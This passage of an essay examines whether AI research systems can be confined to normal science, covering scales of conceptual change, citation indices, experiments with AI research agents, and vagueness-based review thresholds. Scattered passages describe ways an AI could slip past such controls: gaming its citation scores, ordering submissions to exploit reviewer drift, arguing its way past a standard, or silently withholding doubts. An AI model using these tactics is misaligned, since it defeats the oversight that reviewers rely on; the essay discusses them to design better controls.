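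Thagard did see a break near the bottom. He claimed that standard theories of belief revision, logical accounts of how to add and remove beliefs one at a time, could represent the first two ranks but none of the others. A new instance or rule leaves the rest of the network unchanged, whereas the higher changes adjust the hierarchies as a whole. This would be a natural place for a line, but it is much too low for normal science, which could hardly do without the new parts and new concepts above it. Bozdag and De Benedetto also weaken the case for a break. They apply belief-revision methods to networks of concepts and find that one pair of operations, adding and removing material, can produce every change on the list except the last.

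A small example built on their definitions illustrates the operations and shows that a statement's grade depends on the framework it is added to. They require every concept to have a single path to the top of its hierarchy, and they require kind-links to chain together, so that if dolphins are whales and whales are mammals, dolphins are mammals. Suppose that in one framework whales are mammals, mammals and fish are animals, and nobody has classified dolphins. Adding "dolphins are a kind of whale" puts dolphins among the mammals and changes nothing else. In a second framework, dolphins are already classified as fish. The same addition gives them two separate paths to the top, one through fish and one through mammals, so the community has to remove a link. Accepting the sentence is therefore a change of rank 4 in the first framework and rank 7 in the second.

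Since the ranking depends only on a written-down network, a designer could apply it to a field's textbooks or to an AI's own concepts, if there were a reliable way to extract them. A program could compare two versions of the network and list the changes. But it would miss rank 8, the most radical change, which Bozdag and De Benedetto leave out because it is a change in how people interpret the network from outside. The links might all stay the same while their meaning changed.

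Research can only partly be graded this way in advance. A proposal to reclassify some group of organisms can be ranked before the work begins. A proposal to study cathode rays would have ranked very low, but Roentgen's study of them produced a new concept. A grade given to a proposal is therefore provisional, and somebody has to grade the research again once it has produced a result.

The scale also applies to undramatic subjects. Thagard (1990) illustrated the degrees of conceptual change with the history of the concept of acid, a term that chemists have used through several theories.

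### Four kinds of novelty

tsvibt, whose name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, approaches the question from inside a mind. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) he sorts new understanding by how it fits with what the mind already has.

Endosystemic novelty fits in beside the existing parts, as a new word fits into a language. Diasystemic novelty consists of many shifts throughout the system that form a pattern, like a change in grammar. Parasystemic novelty forms a fairly self-contained system alongside the rest, as scientific jargon does. Ectosystemic novelty stays outside the system and barely connects to it, like a foreign language one has encountered but not learned. In programming, the four might be adding a function, rewriting the code in a different style, using someone else's library, and exchanging messages with a separate program.

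Benson-Tilsen says that these are overlapping regions rather than categories, as the move from Newton's physics to quantum physics shows. He thinks that for most people this move is closer to parasystemic, though other writers often treat it as a shift throughout a whole outlook. On his view, most people keep three separate systems (their everyday sense of how objects behave, Newton's mechanics and quantum mechanics) and use each where it works. An AI could likewise keep the field's framework intact for writing reports and use a second one for choosing its experiments. There would then be no simple answer to whether it had changed its framework.

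The classification separates the size of a change from how widely it spreads, which the other scales conflate. *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* compares endosystemic novelty to movement along one axis of a space, and diasystemic novelty to movement in a direction that lies partly along many axes. Suppose a working framework has 100 elements, each with its own axis. An endosystemic change might move one element by 1 and leave the other 99 unchanged, while a diasystemic change might move all 100 by 0.1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of the second movement is the square root of 100 × 0.01, which is also 1, so the two changes are equally large. But a reviewer who inspected the elements one at a time and ignored any movement below 0.2 would catch the first change and miss the second.

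The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to put the elements of a real framework on axes, but the danger they illustrate is plausible. Benson-Tilsen's example of a diasystemic change in mathematics is the move from stating problems in sentences to stating them in symbols, which changed each problem very little but greatly changed how people did algebra. He guesses, without offering evidence, that AI systems will acquire changes like this mostly through their own accumulating ideas and less by reading about them. If he is right, restricting what an AI may read or cite would not prevent such changes.

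All four kinds are relative to a particular mind. Benson-Tilsen notes that functional programming, a style of writing code, is diasystemic for some people, and it is presumably routine for those who learned it first. The classification is therefore a better guide to an AI's working framework than to a field's. But it is hard to apply in advance, because an idea's kind depends on what the mind does with it after acquiring it. For example, a new way of handling evidence may start as one more technique and end up changing every conclusion the AI draws.

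### Counting citations

The disruption index grades a paper without anyone having to read it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017 for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. The reasoning is that a paper which extends earlier work will tend to share its citations with that work, while a paper which displaces earlier work will tend to take them over. The index is:

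D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose that five years after a paper is published, 60 later papers cite it but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only its references. Its index is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2, which is mildly disruptive. If researchers in a neighbouring field then publish 200 more papers that cite its references but not the paper itself, the index falls to 40 / 400, or 0.1, although the paper is the same and the people who cite it treat it as before.

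Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index widely known with *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that the average index of papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues attributed the fall to faulty records. If a database lists a paper with no references, *b* and *c* are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score if it is cited. The invented paper above would go from 0.2 to 80 / 80, or 1, if a database lost its reference list. Holst and colleagues argued that such records are more common for older work, so the average would fall even if science had not changed.

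Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains without those papers, even in the dataset their critics preferred. Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued separately in 2024 that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which by itself lowers the index. The evidence for some decline seems stronger than the evidence for its size. For a designer, it matters more that an error in one bibliographic record can move a paper from near the middle of the scale to the top.

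The index also doesn't measure framework change. Park, Leahey and Funk give the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA a high score of 0.62. Yet according to Wray, Bird argued that this discovery required little or no revision of existing frameworks. Later biologists cited the DNA paper without also citing its references because it opened a new field, which doesn't require overturning an old one.

The index is a convenient single number, but it is available years too late to be used in deciding whether an AI may begin a project. It reflects a field's citing habits, so it can't be used to assess an AI's working framework. An AI that wrote many papers could also lower its own scores by citing the older work whenever it cited its own papers. The index might still help to train reviewers, who could grade old proposals, compare their grades with the resulting papers' later scores, and examine the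 mismatches.

### A partial order

The attempts to build a scale yield at least three quantities that vary separately: how severe the conceptual change is, how many parts of the framework it affects, and how far existing standards fall short of settling whether it is right. A reviewer could record a profile with a score for each. With invented scores, the discovery of neon might be (5, 2, 0), because it added a new concept, affected two parts of the framework, and caused no dispute about standards. Copernicus's astronomy might be (7, 40, 8), which is higher on all three, so it departs further from its framework by any reasonable measure.

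A new statistical method that spreads through a laboratory's work gets (2, 60, 0). It affects far more parts than neon did, but its most severe change is milder. Neither is more novel than the other until somebody decides how many affected parts are worth one rank of severity. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because only some pairs can be ranked. Novelty in research appears to be ordered this way, with the first quantity changing in steps and the other two more nearly continuously.

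Most of premise 2 still holds. The objector needs only one series with small gaps, even if not every piece of research lies on it, and one can probably construct such a series by letting a reframing affect one more concept at a time. But the objector can no longer assume that neighbours in the series are alike in every way that matters. Two proposals might each affect twelve concepts, while only one of them redefines a word in a safety rule.

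A restriction is therefore safer if it uses a profile of these quantities rather than a single score, and it can give the most weight to the quantity closest to the harm in question. For example, if the worry is that people will be unable to check the work, the reviewer should ask whether existing standards could settle the result. The threshold at which a rule should begin to apply is a separate decision.

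To grade a piece of research, reviewers need a written description of the framework and a named community, and they need to revisit the grade once the results are in. To grade the AI's working framework, they also need the AI's notes and intermediate reasoning, the equivalent of Faraday's diary, in a form that people can compare from month to month. It is uncertain whether such notes would faithfully show the concepts an AI reasons with, and a grade based on them can be no more reliable than the notes are.

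## Find out whether an AI can solve puzzles without questioning its framework

A reviewer can grade how far research departs from its framework, but perhaps hardly any useful research would get a zero. If so, the inseparability claim is true, and a rule against all reframing would also rule out the puzzles people wanted the AI to solve.

Questioning a framework is different from changing it. Some of Newton's successors questioned the inverse-square law, but the law survived. A designer can try to prevent questioning by restricting the AI's thinking, so that it may not question the framework while it works, or try to prevent change by restricting only its outputs, so that it may think whatever it likes but is limited in the results it may hand over.

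### Two times for the same process

Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, people try to improve an easily measured score, such as the speed of a program. Normal science has no single score, but people can still check their results with experiments and formal methods such as proof. In conceptual research, experiments and formal methods help little, so people have to weigh the arguments themselves.

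In the comments, one reader objected that normal science depends heavily on conceptual thinking, and gave an example from the week before. Nerve cells signal to each other by releasing small molecules called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap, the synaptic cleft, and cells later reabsorb them. The reader wanted to know how long reabsorption takes. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10.

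The reader then imagined a researcher called Emma, who avoids conceptual work and changes her mind only in response to tests. Emma first suspects that one of the measurements is wrong, but both results hold up when she repeats the experiments. Most other methods she tries give about 10 milliseconds, but she can still reliably reproduce the 1-millisecond result. She concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method.

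Emma never asks what each experiment measured. According to the reader, the shorter time is how long the molecules take to leave the cleft. The people who reported it as a reabsorption time had assumed that reabsorption clears the cleft, but the molecules probably just diffuse out. Nobody had written this assumption down, so Emma had no hypothesis to test.

A little arithmetic, which the reader did not supply, shows how the two numbers could fit together. Suppose that molecules leave the cleft both by diffusion and by reabsorption, each at a constant rate. The rates add, and each rate is one divided by the average time, so:

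1/t(clearing) = 1/t(diffusion) + 1/t(reabsorption)

If clearing takes 1 millisecond and reabsorption alone would take 10, diffusion alone would take about 1.1. Both laboratories measured correctly, and reabsorption accounts for only about a tenth of the clearing. The formula could be tested with a drug that blocks reabsorption, which should lengthen the clearing time from 1 millisecond to about 1.1. If reabsorption did all the clearing, the drug would keep the molecules in the cleft for much longer. Real synapses are more complicated, and the reader was not certain of the physiology, but the point about assumptions doesn't depend on the details.

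The example supports a mild version of the inseparability claim. Giving up a rule for interpreting an experiment is a reframing, but it doesn't require anyone to redefine "reabsorption" or "diffusion", the way physicists had to redefine "current" to accept Ohm's law. The change would probably fall near the bottom of Thagard's ranking. The example also concerns only one puzzle, and routine calculations may never need a thought like this. The reader believed that conceptual work supports normal science in other, perhaps more common, ways, but didn't describe them.

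Even the mild version is a problem for a restriction on thinking. An AI that obeyed the restriction would work like Emma, who runs many careful experiments and learns very little from them. The designer could let the AI doubt only minor assumptions, but an investigator often can't tell how much depends on an assumption before questioning it. For example, when a result doesn't fit, the cause could be anything from a loose wire to a mistake in a supposed law of nature.

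### Having an idea and checking it

Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that he divides research by the tools people have for evaluating it, whatever thinking went into it. If an AI suggested that reabsorption takes longer than clearing the cleft, people could plausibly test it. For the same reason, he doesn't count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual research. It was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, but people could evaluate it with experiments and formal methods.

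This reply supports a rule that restricts only outputs, under which the AI may question anything as long as people can test what it hands over. But the relativity example shows that this rule would not confine the AI to normal science. It would allow one of the largest framework changes in the history of physics and block a modest philosophy essay. A laboratory might still want the rule if it mainly worries about work that people cannot check.

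The reader was not satisfied, because people also need to know whether a piece of research is missing an important idea. If an AI names a missing idea, they can usually check it, but if it says that the research looks good, they can't verify that nothing is missing. The reader had already found that language models sometimes approve of an analysis without mentioning a serious confusion in it. Training an AI to produce insights that people can verify doesn't reveal how many others it fails to produce.

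Another commenter suggested settling for an AI that at least raises the considerations it already knows about, and isn't much worse at this than human researchers. A laboratory could compare the two by giving a hundred papers with known conceptual faults to an AI and to human referees, and counting how many faults each finds. If the AI finds 60 and the referees find 55, the AI is no worse at finding faults of that sort. The count leaves out faults that neither the AI nor anyone else has noticed.

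Carlsmith thought that this problem was much the same in other sciences, and that companies would have commercial reasons to solve it. He was asking whether alignment research is harder to automate than other fields, so a difficulty that all fields share mattered less to him than it does to someone restricting an AI's outputs. An AI that has learned not to submit reframings might return the 1-millisecond figure without comment. A reviewer would see an ordinary result and could not tell whether the AI had missed the assumption or had noticed it and kept quiet because of the rule. An output rule should therefore let the AI report doubts about any assumption, even if it is not allowed to act on them.

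Another commenter thought Carlsmith's division was a distraction and that he should have described a spectrum from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress. On this commenter's account, people judge ideas partly by new evidence and partly by their sense of what is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they know. Some people have a much better sense than others. In a science like biology, those people work out the answer from hints, then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. Supporters of plate tectonics, for example, could always find another line of evidence at the mid-Atlantic ridge. Philosophers usually have no comparable source of evidence, so bad ideas in philosophy can last indefinitely. Carlsmith was happy with the spectrum but wanted to stay clear about what makes research easy to verify. He thought experiments and formal methods were among the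 most important factors.

The spectrum would suit a restriction on outputs, because reviewers can ask how they would test a result without deciding whether it counts as normal science. But it is another continuum, so the designer still has to choose a threshold. Ideas also move along it. Alfred Wegener's proposal that continents drift was hard to verify in 1912 and much easier to verify by the 1960s, after ships had surveyed the ocean floor. A rule based on ease of checking would have blocked the idea at first and allowed it fifty years later. The spectrum makes things worse for a restriction on thinking, because the people who solve problems early use the kind of private judgement that the restriction would suppress.

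### What AI researchers have managed so far

These arguments don't settle how much questioning useful research needs in practice, but AI systems now attempt enough research to provide some evidence. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two papers to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

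The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, no lower than for quality, clarity or significance, so lack of originality was not the main problem.

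The agents had started well, with ideas close to those in the original papers, but they rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. As instructed, they had other AI tools review their drafts, and these reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers found later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

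These agents were free to question their approach but mostly failed to do so. They could still write working code, but they could not answer an open research question. This somewhat supports the inseparability claim, although the agents also exceeded page limits and misjudged how much time they had, which has nothing to do with frameworks. They also needed to rethink the design of a study, which is much narrower than the framework of machine learning. Kirgis and colleagues note that they could study only two papers, and that the graders knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods. They plan to test newer models.

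AI has done much better in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results by an internal version of its model Astra on ten problems in fields ranging from group theory to lattice cryptography. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had been unsolved for at least ten years. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Quartz reported that the Lean files contain no placeholders for unproved steps.

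This was much stronger checking than in February, when OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that they were hard to verify without expert review. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians meant, which is the kind of question Emma never asked. The success rate is also unclear because, as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had attempted without solving. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

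An earlier result is more informative about reframing. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's roughly 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Jeannot (2026) writes in *The Industrialization of Research* that the model built its counterexamples with tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Using those tools on a geometry problem changes which methods seem relevant to it, so the solution involved a reframing. Yet mathematicians could examine the result by standards they already accepted. The model had solved a puzzle and slightly changed the field's framework at once, so a rule that allowed puzzle-solving but not changes to the framework would have had to reject the solution.

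None of this amounts to a scientific revolution. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) surveyed AI's contributions across the sciences and concluded that AI had not yet made a discovery comparable to the most transformative ones in history. AI's greatest successes generally solved specific, existing problems within established frameworks. He also reports doubts about how new some results were. When Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating agents, suggested a treatment for a form of leukaemia, the chemist Derek Lowe objected that researchers had already investigated the pathway it targeted. Jedlička consulted many of his sources in June 2026, before the ten results in August, but those results also answered questions that people had already posed.

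The survey isn't evidence that more capable AI systems would stay within normal science without restrictions. A survey of published discoveries also can't detect changes in an AI's working framework.

### Models that stop at a date

Jeannot suggests a thought experiment that would test more directly whether an AI can change a framework, in which we give it all the scientific data available up to 1905 and ask it to discover special relativity. He sees little reason to be confident that current language models could do it, because they recombine what they have learned, whereas relativity required physicists to abandon part of what they had learned.

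Researchers have built models that could take tests like this. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which is about a model of classical Chinese, describes several others. TypewriterLM learned from about 54 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in English texts from 1700 to 1913. Those texts end too late for a test on special relativity but early enough for one on general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The training texts of another model, GPT-1900, end early enough for both.

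Later knowledge can leak into these models, for example through a modern account of an old event. *A Language Model from 1913* tests for leaks with 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. One test measures how improbable a model rates each event's description, and the other checks whether the model can recall the event. The models generally show no knowledge of events after their dates, but the probability test isn't enough to rule out leaks. The recall test works only if the model can recall events from before its date. A model that can't will also fail to recall later events that leaked in, so it will appear to have no leaks.

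Grading the answers would be difficult even if nothing had leaked. In 1905 most physicists thought that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Hendrik Lorentz's theory kept the ether and at first explained the known data about as well as Einstein's did. Henri Poincaré worked out much of the same mathematics as Einstein but was also unwilling to give up the ether. A model could therefore produce the right equations without changing the framework. The examiners would also have to avoid hinting at the answer. And we would learn little from a failure, since TypewriterLM is small by current standards and very few physicists of 1905 would have passed.

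Models like these could test the inseparability claim without having to make a discovery as large as Einstein's. Researchers could ask a model for results from the years just after its cutoff date, including some that historians regard as normal science and some that needed new concepts. They could then train it further on puzzles from before that date and test it again. If it improved only on the ordinary results, the two abilities would look separable. If it always improved on both together, Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars would look apt.

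### What confinement would give up

Confining AI to normal science might do little harm at present, since AI is not changing frameworks anyway. The harm would grow as the systems improved, and it would be hard to see, because nobody can count the discoveries a field fails to make. Djajadikerta calls the danger "hypernormal science", in which prediction within current models keeps improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of question.

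His example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found that they were highest in low-lying districts. Farr blamed noxious air that collected there, but those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could usefully have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. But it could not have derived the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind. More recently, a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems learned to predict orbits accurately but acquired no representation of gravity.

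Djajadikerta also cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about five per cent narrower. He suggests that AI draws people towards problems with plenty of existing data. That is plausible, though a pattern in published papers can't by itself show what caused it.

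Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, gives a general argument that these losses are large. He imagines every possible framework *f* as having a cost *C(f)*, which increases with what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures. Science then improves its framework step by step:

f(next) = f(now) − η ∇C(f(now))

The gradient ∇C points in the direction in which cost rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way, and η sets the step size. A search like this goes downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley. It can't cross a ridge into a deeper valley, because the first steps would raise the cost.

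This is only an analogy, because nobody can calculate *C* for a real framework. If it is roughly right, it counts against both the accumulation claim and confinement. An AI that took only small steps, each an improvement, would tend to settle at the bottom of the nearest valley and would never accumulate a framework change. Confinement would then be easier to achieve than the objector thinks, but it would also sacrifice more, since the AI couldn't reach the deeper valleys.

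Mabrok's best example of someone crossing a ridge concerns the lift on a wing. The usual theory relies on an assumption called the Kutta condition, which fails for wings with several sharp edges or none, and for unsteady flows such as those around insects. A researcher named Taha spent years studying the history of mechanics, without publishing anything from that work, and found a neglected nineteenth-century principle. He used it to derive a theory of lift that includes the Kutta condition as a special case.

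Mabrok would like AI to do more of this. He admits that an AI trained on existing science might only recombine it, but replies that the written record also contains abandoned ideas like the one Taha used. He adds that an AI has no career to protect and doesn't inherit the pressures that keep people in a framework. Djajadikerta's essay gives a reason to doubt this. Systems that automate whole research projects often judge their own ideas by simulated peer review or by agreement with established results. A new framework would score badly on both, much as it does with human reviewers.

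Mabrok proposes five kinds of AI for exploring frameworks. A restriction on thinking would exclude nearly all of them. A restriction on outputs that blocked only finished framework changes would leave room for several:

| Proposed system | What it would do | Under a restriction on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Historical retrieval | Match abandoned frameworks with current problems | Could suggest a match but not develop it |
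| Anomaly clustering | Find what a field's failures have in common | Allowed |
| Counterfactual science | Develop a science from different starting assumptions | Forbidden |
| Formalism translation | Restate known results in another mathematical language | Probably allowed |
| Adversarial review | Ask whether a proposal uses the right framework | Allowed as criticism |

The forbidden kind of AI would do disruptive science, and it isn't clear that anyone knows how to build one well. According to Djajadikerta, it would need a rule for telling good frameworks from bad ones, and the obvious candidates fall short. One candidate is simplicity. A program called AI Feynman looks for the simplest equation that fits a set of data, and it found all 100 equations in a test set where earlier software found 71. But people had supplied clean data and chosen the variables, and the equations were already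 known. Another candidate is a good analogy with something familiar. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a plum pudding, with electrons scattered through a sphere of positive charge. His model was simple, used a familiar analogy and agreed with what physicists then knew, but it was wrong.

Some enthusiasts for AI in science expect to divide the work much as confinement would. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) think that AI is superb at exploring the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for possibilities already latent in what exists, and that the overwhelming majority of papers may belong there. People would create new conceptual frames and decide which possibilities matter. This is a prediction about what AI and people each do best, not a safety rule, but it suggests that a confined AI would still have an enormous amount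 to do.

Leaving puzzles to AI may make people less able to change the framework. Jimenez and colleagues worry that people who hand over hard thinking to AI will lose the patience and tolerance of uncertainty from which original ideas come. Jeannot expects that institutions may train fewer doctoral students if an AI can do in hours what takes a student three years. Yet Kuhn thought that the people who recognise an anomaly are usually those who know precisely what to expect, and scientists learn what to expect by solving puzzles. A laboratory that reserves framework change for people would therefore have to keep some of them solving puzzles, including ones that the AI could solve faster.

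## Set a threshold where there is no natural break

After reviewers grade a piece of research, they still have to decide whether to allow it. According to the line claim, they have no principled way to decide borderline cases, because neighbouring pieces of research hardly differ. Philosophers who study vagueness disagree about how to answer the argument of the heap, but they agree about the cases that matter most to a designer.

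### Three theories of vagueness

Suppose reviewers have arranged 101 pieces of research in order of novelty. Piece 0 is a routine calculation, piece 100 is Copernicus's astronomy, and each piece is only slightly more novel than the one before. Everyone agrees that piece 0 is not a framework change and that piece 100 is. The argument from small steps needs the premise that if a piece is not a framework change, the next one isn't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes several ways to resist this premise.

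On the epistemic theory, "framework change" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. For example, piece 58 might be the first framework change. The premise is then false at exactly one place, the boundary. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a word's boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, and that nobody could know all those dispositions. Near the boundary, a reviewer who classified a piece correctly would be right only by luck. Even supporters of the theory admit that it is hard to believe.

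Supervaluationists think that usage leaves the boundary undecided. Different acceptable ways of making the term precise might put the first framework change anywhere from piece 40 to piece 70. On this view, a statement is true if it holds on all of them and false if it fails on all of them. So it is true that piece 80 is a framework change, false that piece 20 is, and neither true nor false that piece 55 is. The premise is false, because every way of making the term precise puts a boundary somewhere. Oddly, it is also true that some piece is the last one before the boundary, but not true of any particular piece that it is the last.

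Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. Let the truth of "piece *n* is not a framework change" be 1 − *n*/100, and use the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule for conditional statements:

truth(if A, then B) = the smaller of 1 and 1 − truth(A) + truth(B)

Each step from one piece to the next is then 0.99 true, which explains why it looks reasonable. But the argument uses a hundred such steps, and the small losses add up to a completely false conclusion. Critics ask what a degree of truth is and where the exact numbers come from. They also point out that two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness without either being redder than the other. Novelty has the same problem, as the comparison between neon and a new statistical method showed.

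On all three theories, piece 0 and piece 100 keep the classifications everyone had given them, and the premise is not wholly true. Some philosophers have instead accepted the paradox and concluded that vague terms are incoherent or apply to nothing. Someone who objects to confinement can't easily agree, because they predict that an AI will reach a framework change by small steps. If "framework change" is incoherent or applies to nothing, that prediction is meaningless or false.

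None of this helps a designer place a threshold. If the epistemic theory is right, nobody can find the boundary, and on the other two theories there is no single sharp boundary. Even if a designer could find one, it would only mark where a word stops applying, and danger might begin somewhere else.

### Choosing a line instead of finding one

A legislature can set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour even though nothing special happens to a car between 30 and 31. It picks a line because drivers need to know what the police will punish, and it doesn't claim that the line is a natural division between safe and unsafe driving.

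Such a line is arbitrary in that there is no good reason to prefer 30 to 31, but this does little harm. There is still good reason to prefer 30 to 90. Premise 3 of the argument from small steps requires a difference between two neighbours that justifies treating them differently. A legislature doesn't need such a difference, because it has to draw a line somewhere in that region.

The alternative to a numerical speed limit is to tell people to drive at a reasonable speed and let a court decide afterwards what was reasonable. Lawyers call the numerical limit a rule and the alternative a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Lawmakers have to work out a rule's content before anyone acts, so rules are expensive to write. A standard gets its content after people have acted, so it costs more each time somebody interprets or applies it.

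The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends largely on the number of cases. Suppose a laboratory needs 500 hours to write a detailed rule on reframing and half an hour to apply it to each proposal. A standard such as "no unreasonable departures from accepted theory" takes 20 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each proposal. The rule takes less time overall if there are at least 51 proposals. A human research group might need more than a decade to produce that many doubtful proposals, but an AI might do so in a morning.

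Rules also fail in predictable ways. A speed limit forbids some speeds that are harmless on an empty road and permits some that are dangerous in fog. A standard can take such circumstances into account, but it leaves room for argument, and an AI may be very good at arguing that its proposal is reasonable. It makes sense to use a rule for most proposals and a standard for the few that the rule handles badly.

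### How often a threshold goes wrong

Suppose reviewers combine their grades into one novelty score from 0 to 10. The score equals the work's true novelty plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that work with a true novelty of 8 is dangerous and work at 4 is harmless.

If the laboratory blocks everything that scores above 6, a dangerous piece gets through when its score is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. The rule also stops 2.3 per cent of the harmless work, because 6 is equally far from 4 and 8. Lowering the threshold to 5 lets through only about 0.1 per cent of the dangerous work but stops 16 per cent of the harmless work.

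An error rate of 0.1 per cent sounds reassuring until an AI makes a thousand dangerous attempts:

| Threshold | Dangerous pieces allowed, out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one gets through | Harmless work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 23 | almost certain | 2.3% |
| 5 | about 1.4 | 74% | 16% |
| 3.74 | about 0.01 | 1% | 60% |

To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all thousand, the laboratory must set the threshold below the true novelty of harmless work, which blocks most of that work. A threshold of 5 may be tolerable if each failure does limited damage, but a single noisy score is not enough protection if one failure would be a catastrophe.

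The best position depends on a ratio, *R*. It is the number of dangerous proposals times the cost of allowing one, divided by the number of harmless proposals times the cost of stopping one. For the numbers in this example, the threshold with the lowest total cost is:

t = 6 − (ln R) / 4

The threshold belongs at 6 when the two products are equal, which makes *R* 1, and at 5 when *R* is about 55. If dangerous and harmless proposals are equally common, choosing 5 means treating a mistake about a dangerous proposal as about 55 times as bad as a mistake about a harmless one. If harmless proposals are a hundred times as common, it means treating the mistake about a dangerous proposal as about 5,500 times as bad. People can disagree about how bad each mistake is without finding a natural break in novelty.

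The hundredfold case is also awkward for the staff. With 1,000 dangerous proposals and 100,000 harmless ones, a threshold of 5 blocks nearly 17,000 proposals, 94 per cent of them harmless. The researchers whose work is blocked will usually be right to complain, even though the threshold works as its designers intended.

### A review band, and where the band should stop

The laboratory could set a review band, allowing everything that scores below 5, refusing everything above 7, and sending the doubtful cases in between to human reviewers. The reviewers would then see about 16 per cent of the dangerous work and 16 per cent of the harmless work.

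This works better than a plain threshold of 6 only if the reviewers misjudge less than about 14 per cent of the cases they see. If they misjudge 10 per cent, the laboratory ends up allowing 1.7 per cent of the dangerous work and stopping 1.7 per cent of the harmless work, which is only a little better than the plain threshold. At 1 per cent, both figures fall to about 0.3 per cent. Reviewers should therefore have information that the score leaves out, such as the AI's notes or an independent test. If they only reread the summary that produced the score, they will tend to repeat the score's mistakes.

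The band also has edges, and the objector can ask why a score of 5 deserves review when 4.99 doesn't. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. The line between clear and borderline cases is as blurred as the original line, and adding a second band around each edge only creates more edges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is a serious difficulty for theories that divide statements into the true, the false and the indeterminate, because no finite number of divisions seems to be enough. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury proposed that vague words have no boundaries at all, and that being red is more like being drawn towards a magnetic pole than like fitting into a pigeonhole.

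This is less of a problem for a laboratory than for a theory of meaning. The edges are stipulated in both cases, but a laboratory can calculate the effect of moving them slightly. Neither 5 nor 4.9 is obviously the wrong lower edge. Moving it from 5 to 4.9 would catch about 0.4 more dangerous pieces per thousand and send about 25 more harmless pieces per thousand to review.

The edge would matter more if work just inside the band received weeks of scrutiny while work just outside it received none. A laboratory can make the change more gradual by checking a random sample of the work that scores below 5, perhaps one piece in fifty at a score of 3 and one in five at 4.8. The laboratory would also learn from the sample how often the score is wrong.

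Some research on vagueness suggests that the order in which reviewers see proposals may affect their verdicts. In the "forced march" version of the heap paradox, a speaker classifies the cases one at a time, in order. The philosopher Diana Raffman proposed that when the speaker switches to the other answer, they would also now reclassify several cases from just before the switch. If reviewers behave this way, an AI could take advantage of it by submitting its proposals from the mildest to the boldest. Reviewers could shuffle the proposals and occasionally include old ones to check whether their judgements have changed.

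### When a threshold fails

The calculations so far assume that danger lies high on the scale, but harm can also rise sharply at a low level of novelty. Suppose a reframing with a true novelty of 3 changes the AI's concept of a poison. A threshold of 5 lets it through about 98 per cent of the time. Better scoring would let it through even more often, because its score would be more reliably low. Better scoring therefore can't replace a separate check on the concepts that rules rely on.

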